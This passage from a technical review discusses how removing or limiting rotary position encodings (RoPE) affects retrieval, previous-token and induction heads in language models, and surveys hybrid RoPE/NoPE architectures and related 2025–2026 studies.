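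### What retrieving a planted fact measures

An induction circuit can help with these tests, but the scores don't measure it directly. In the test that plants four keys and asks about one, every planted sentence ends with "is:" and a number. The prompt also ends with "is:", but other words separate it from the key. A circuit that matches only the last few tokens therefore matches all four sentences equally well, and copying the number from any one of them would score about 25%. The model with RoPE and NoPE layers did no better, at 25.6%. Choosing the right number also requires using the key, which an ordinary induction head can't do alone. Once the model has written the first few digits, induction could supply the rest.

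*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) identifies retrieval heads by how often their strongest attention falls on a fact planted in the context when the model is about to answer. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling 87 of these heads cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram says that retrieval heads and induction heads need not be the same, since a retrieval head may find the fact that answers a question without any repeated tokens. A model could therefore lose accuracy on planted facts while its induction heads still worked, or keep its accuracy with fewer induction heads.

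In the same study, Bayram set the 32 slowest of each retrieval head's 128 dimensions to zero, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions lowered it only to 98%. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models have a prominent band of RoPE dimensions, and that removing the rotation from the dimensions below it, without erasing their content, has little effect. Together the results suggest that retrieval needs the content in the slow dimensions but not their rotation.

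### Which heads survive the removal?

No published study seems to have measured previous-token and induction heads before and after removing RoPE. In theory, the removal should damage previous-token heads first. In an ideal rotary previous-token head, every token has the same query and key, so all logits are equal without the rotation. At position 1,000, the head's attention to the previous token falls from nearly 100% to 0.1%. An induction head that matches content and uses mainly slowly rotating dimension pairs should change much less.

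A test on individual heads supports the first half of this prediction. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) describes removing the part of a head's query-key match that carries the rotational phase. This disrupted attention by position in certain previous-token heads, but for 92% to 99% of heads it changed induction by less than 0.01. Induction did not always depend on the model's strongest previous-token head. In Llama, the strongest was in the first layer, but induction depended on one in the middle of the model.

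Further training must replace what such heads did. No first-layer head can find offset 1 without an encoding, so a head in a later layer would have to take over that role. The damaged heads may help it, since working out positions from a BOS token requires a head that attends evenly. This would explain how a model could adapt within 2 billion tokens, but nobody has looked for such a change.

Africa's experiments on Llama2-7B show that the matching step changes too. Models with RoPE have unusually large entries in their queries and keys, mostly in the slow pairs. After the removal, the queries had 39% fewer of these entries and the keys had 11% fewer. Replacing the largest such entry in each head with its average cut the original model's accuracy on the hidden number from 100% to zero. The modified model stayed at 60%, so it evidently retrieves the number in a different way, though the test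 doesn't identify the heads responsible.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) replicates only part of the original claim. It reports that removing the main rotary encoding (RoPE) from a nine-billion-parameter model during training raised the loss by about 0.12 nats, and that the loss recovered quickly. However, most of the model's layers use linear attention, which processes tokens in order and so supplies positional information without RoPE. The team trained and evaluated the model at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and did not test longer texts.

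Sakana AI, where Gelberg and colleagues developed the method, has released the modified Llama2-7B, so its heads could be checked without any training. The original and modified models could be run on the same repeated random tokens. Computing previous-token and induction scores by position and distance would then show which heads remained and whether new ones had appeared in other layers.

### Separate layers for the two steps

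A model can also use RoPE in only some layers from the start, instead of removing it at the end. *RoPE to NoPE and Back Again* (Yang et al., 2025) introduced one such design, RNoPE. In RNoPE and SWAN-GPT (2025), the RoPE layers attend only to nearby tokens when the text is long, while the NoPE layers can attend to all of it. Meta's Llama 4 models use a similar design, iRoPE. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and AI21's Jamba also leave RoPE out of their full-attention layers, but their other layers process the text in order instead of using RoPE.

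Combining short-window RoPE layers with later NoPE layers suits the induction circuit. A previous-token head in a RoPE layer needs only a short window, which keeps the rotation angles within the range seen in training and excludes distant positions where the attention score would nearly return to its peak. An induction head in a later NoPE layer can then match the tokens recorded by the previous-token head at any distance. In a common pattern, three RoPE layers are followed by one NoPE layer, so even the first NoPE layer has earlier layers where a previous-token head can form.

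In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) tested such mixtures in models with 376 million to one billion parameters, trained on 4,000-token sequences. Models with both kinds of attention had a lower training loss than those with RoPE alone. On longer texts, limiting the RoPE heads to the last 4,000 tokens and sharpening the attention of the NoPE heads worked much better than rescaling the rotations. A ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head was usually best, and more NoPE heads made results on long texts worse.

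Liu and colleagues also compared the heads within these models and found that, when a prompt asked for a planted fact, the fact was more often among the 64 most-attended tokens of a NoPE head than of a RoPE head. NoPE heads also spread their attention more widely. The circuit would need roughly this division of labor, but the team did not measure previous-token or induction scores.

Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that adding random noise to the RoPE heads harmed long-context tasks more than adding it to the NoPE heads, although the NoPE heads were better at locating the fact. They conclude that NoPE heads locate information only coarsely and rely on the other heads to reduce noise. Another possible explanation is that noise in the RoPE heads corrupts the previous-token information that induction heads need to find a match. But RoPE heads also do much of the model's other local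 processing, which noise would disrupt too. Adding noise only to the RoPE heads with high previous-token scores, and then measuring induction in the NoPE heads, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The split can also occur within individual heads. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) proposes rotating only pairs fast enough to complete a full turn within the training length and leaving the others unrotated, so that no single rotating pair reaches a new angle in a longer text. *AdaRoPE* (2026) instead has the model learn separate rotation speeds for each head, and reports better results than with standard RoPE in four pretrained models. With either approach, the circuit can use the fast pairs for one step and the slow or unrotated pairs for the other within a single layer, but neither guarantees that it will.
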